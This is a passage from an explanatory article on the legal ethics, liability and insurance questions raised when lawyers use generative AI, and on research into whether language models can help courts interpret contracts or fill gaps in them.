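The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and check its output as carefully as the task requires. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. She needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in an engagement letter isn't enough. Texas's ethics committee took a broadly similar approach in Opinion 705 (2025).

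Under Opinion 512, a lawyer also has to tell the client about her use of AI in some situations, such as when the output will influence a significant decision. The buyer's lawyer has a general duty to explain what the client needs to know, which covers the ambiguity no matter who or what noticed it. That duty applies even though she might argue that a flag on one clause wasn't important enough to require disclosing her use of AI. A breach of an ethics rule doesn't automatically make a lawyer liable in negligence, though US courts often accept it as evidence.

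Solicitors in England have no separate code for AI, but the Solicitors Regulation Authority's existing rules require them to work competently, keep clients' affairs confidential and put clients in a position to make informed decisions. The last duty is especially relevant to the unreported flag. In guidance published by The Law Society, Iain Murdoch calls public chatbots a big risk because they don't protect data as a firm-approved system would. He also recommends a different kind of machine-learning tool for strict data extraction, since generative AI creates new text. A solicitor who relied on a chatbot to extract hundreds of delivery dates from contracts could have trouble explaining that choice.

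### Vendors, insurers and invented citations

A lawyer who has to pay may want to pass the loss on to the software company, but vendors' standard terms usually make this difficult. They commonly state that the tool doesn't give legal advice and that the user must check its output, and they limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over the previous year or so. If a small firm pays $6,000 a year, such a cap would leave it with at least $34,000 of the buyer's loss. The firm in this example would have no case anyway, because the tool worked. The vendor's terms matter more when a tool misses the ambiguity altogether.

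English courts can strike out an unreasonable liability cap in a vendor's standard terms, but a professional firm that accepted an ordinary commercial limit may struggle to argue that it is unreasonable. The new EU directive that helps injured patients claim against manufacturers won't help the buyer, because it covers injury to individuals and damage to their property or data, not a company's financial loss on a contract.

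The firm's insurance is a more likely source of payment. A lawyer's professional policy normally covers negligent advice, whatever tools she used. But in 2025 some US insurers, including W. R. Berkley, wrote exclusions for AI-related losses in business liability policies. A broadly worded exclusion might apply even if the real mistake was the lawyer's silence, so a firm would need to check its policy. Solicitors in England must buy insurance on minimum terms that restrict what insurers can exclude, which should make it harder to refuse a client's claim just because AI was involved.

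So far, lawyers have mostly got into trouble over AI for citing court decisions that don't exist. Corbo mentions a lawyer whose brief, written with ChatGPT, cited more than half a dozen of them. Rakoff noted in February 2026 that most published decisions involving generative AI had concerned lawyers' misuse of it. There doesn't seem to be a comparable body of judgments about lawyers misreading clauses with software's help.

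That doesn't show that misread clauses are rare. An opponent can find an invented case in minutes, and a judge can fine the lawyer without anyone having lost money. A misread delivery clause may cause no trouble for years, or none at all if the seller always delivers early. When it does cause a loss, the client has to prove everything described above, and the lawyer's insurer may well settle privately.

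### Judges who consult a language model

The lawyer's reading matters only because a court may choose another one, and some scholars want courts to use language models to make that choice. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested whether models can work out a missing contract term. They took three real contracts, hid a clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. Participants read the rest of the contract and chose among four answers, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, the 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and the six language models 88% on average.

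One contract was for the supply of plastic bottles. The buyer had forecast needing 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. Under the hidden clause, the buyer had to pay for stock that the manufacturer had made based on a forecast. The lawyers did worse than the public here because many chose the more usual arrangement, in which a buyer pays only for signed purchase orders. The models did about as well as the public. But of the 84 model runs that answered this question correctly, none correctly answered a follow-up question about what price the manufacturer could charge.

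Much of the models' success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman gave them only the contract's title, they were still right 68% of the time. In another test, on 119 commercial contracts, mostly from 2026, the models found the hidden term 87% of the time. They were right about 94% of the time when the term followed the usual legal or market position and 60% when it went against it. (These two figures are approximate because a language model sorted the cases.) All six models failed on the same five contracts, and on two of those they all picked the same wrong answer. If several models gave a judge the same answer, their agreement would therefore be weaker confirmation than it appeared.

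The delivery clause is a slightly different problem because its wording is unclear, not missing. A model would probably choose calendar days, the more usual meaning. If this buyer and seller had both understood business days, theirs would be the kind of unusual deal on which the model does worst.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. One of its objections, as Arbel and Hoffman quote it, is that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning", so nobody can test whether a model's interpretation is correct. Hiding a known term is a clever answer because the parties did write that term, but it works only for points they settled. If the buyer meant calendar days and the seller meant business days, they had no agreement to recover. Arbel and Hoffman accept that the gaps that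 reach court may include many that the parties never foresaw or chose not to resolve.

Another objection is that models change their answers when the wording of a question changes slightly. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 insurance disputes to 14 openly available models and GPT-4, wording each question in nine ways. One change was to ask whether the policy covered the loss, "no or yes", instead of "yes or no". Such changes could produce very different conclusions, and the answers matched people's judgments only moderately at best. Newer models seem steadier. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports early results in which leading models were less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, though they still gave some implausible answers.

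Arbel and Hoffman reply that people are inconsistent too. They also reanalysed a study by Jonathan Choi, who had reworded each of five disputed cases 2,000 times. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on no more than 3% of the rewordings in two cases and 2% to 9% in a third. In the other two, it changed its verdict on 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%. A judge who asked the model only once couldn't tell whether rewording the question was likely to change the answer.

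Their proposal takes some account of this. A party could offer a model's answer as evidence, but would have to disclose the model, its version, the exact question and the settings. The other party could then run its own query, and the judge could order further tests or appoint a neutral expert. A lawyer could still try fifty wordings and disclose only the one that helped. The opponent could do the same, which would at least show that the answer changes with the wording, but both clients would pay for the extra work.

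Arbel and Hoffman also suggest "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties name the model that will help resolve any missing or ambiguous term. Sensible parties would then run the draft through that model before signing. If the model read "30 days" as calendar days and both sides left the wording alone, they might have accepted that reading, or one of them might have disliked it and kept quiet to save the deal. Arbel and Hoffman would let courts examine how the parties used models while drafting to find out which. Under such a system, a stored flag that both sides had seen would matter far more than it does now, though it would still be simpler to add the word "calendar" to the contract.

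In their view, a judge who privately asks a model what the parties would have agreed is commissioning an expert report that nobody can cross-examine, so she should tell the parties first. They don't support letting a model write the decision. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to write parts of his award, but in December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds without deciding whether the accusation was true. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that help judges interpret and apply the law as high-risk, and a recital quoted by Corbo states that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".
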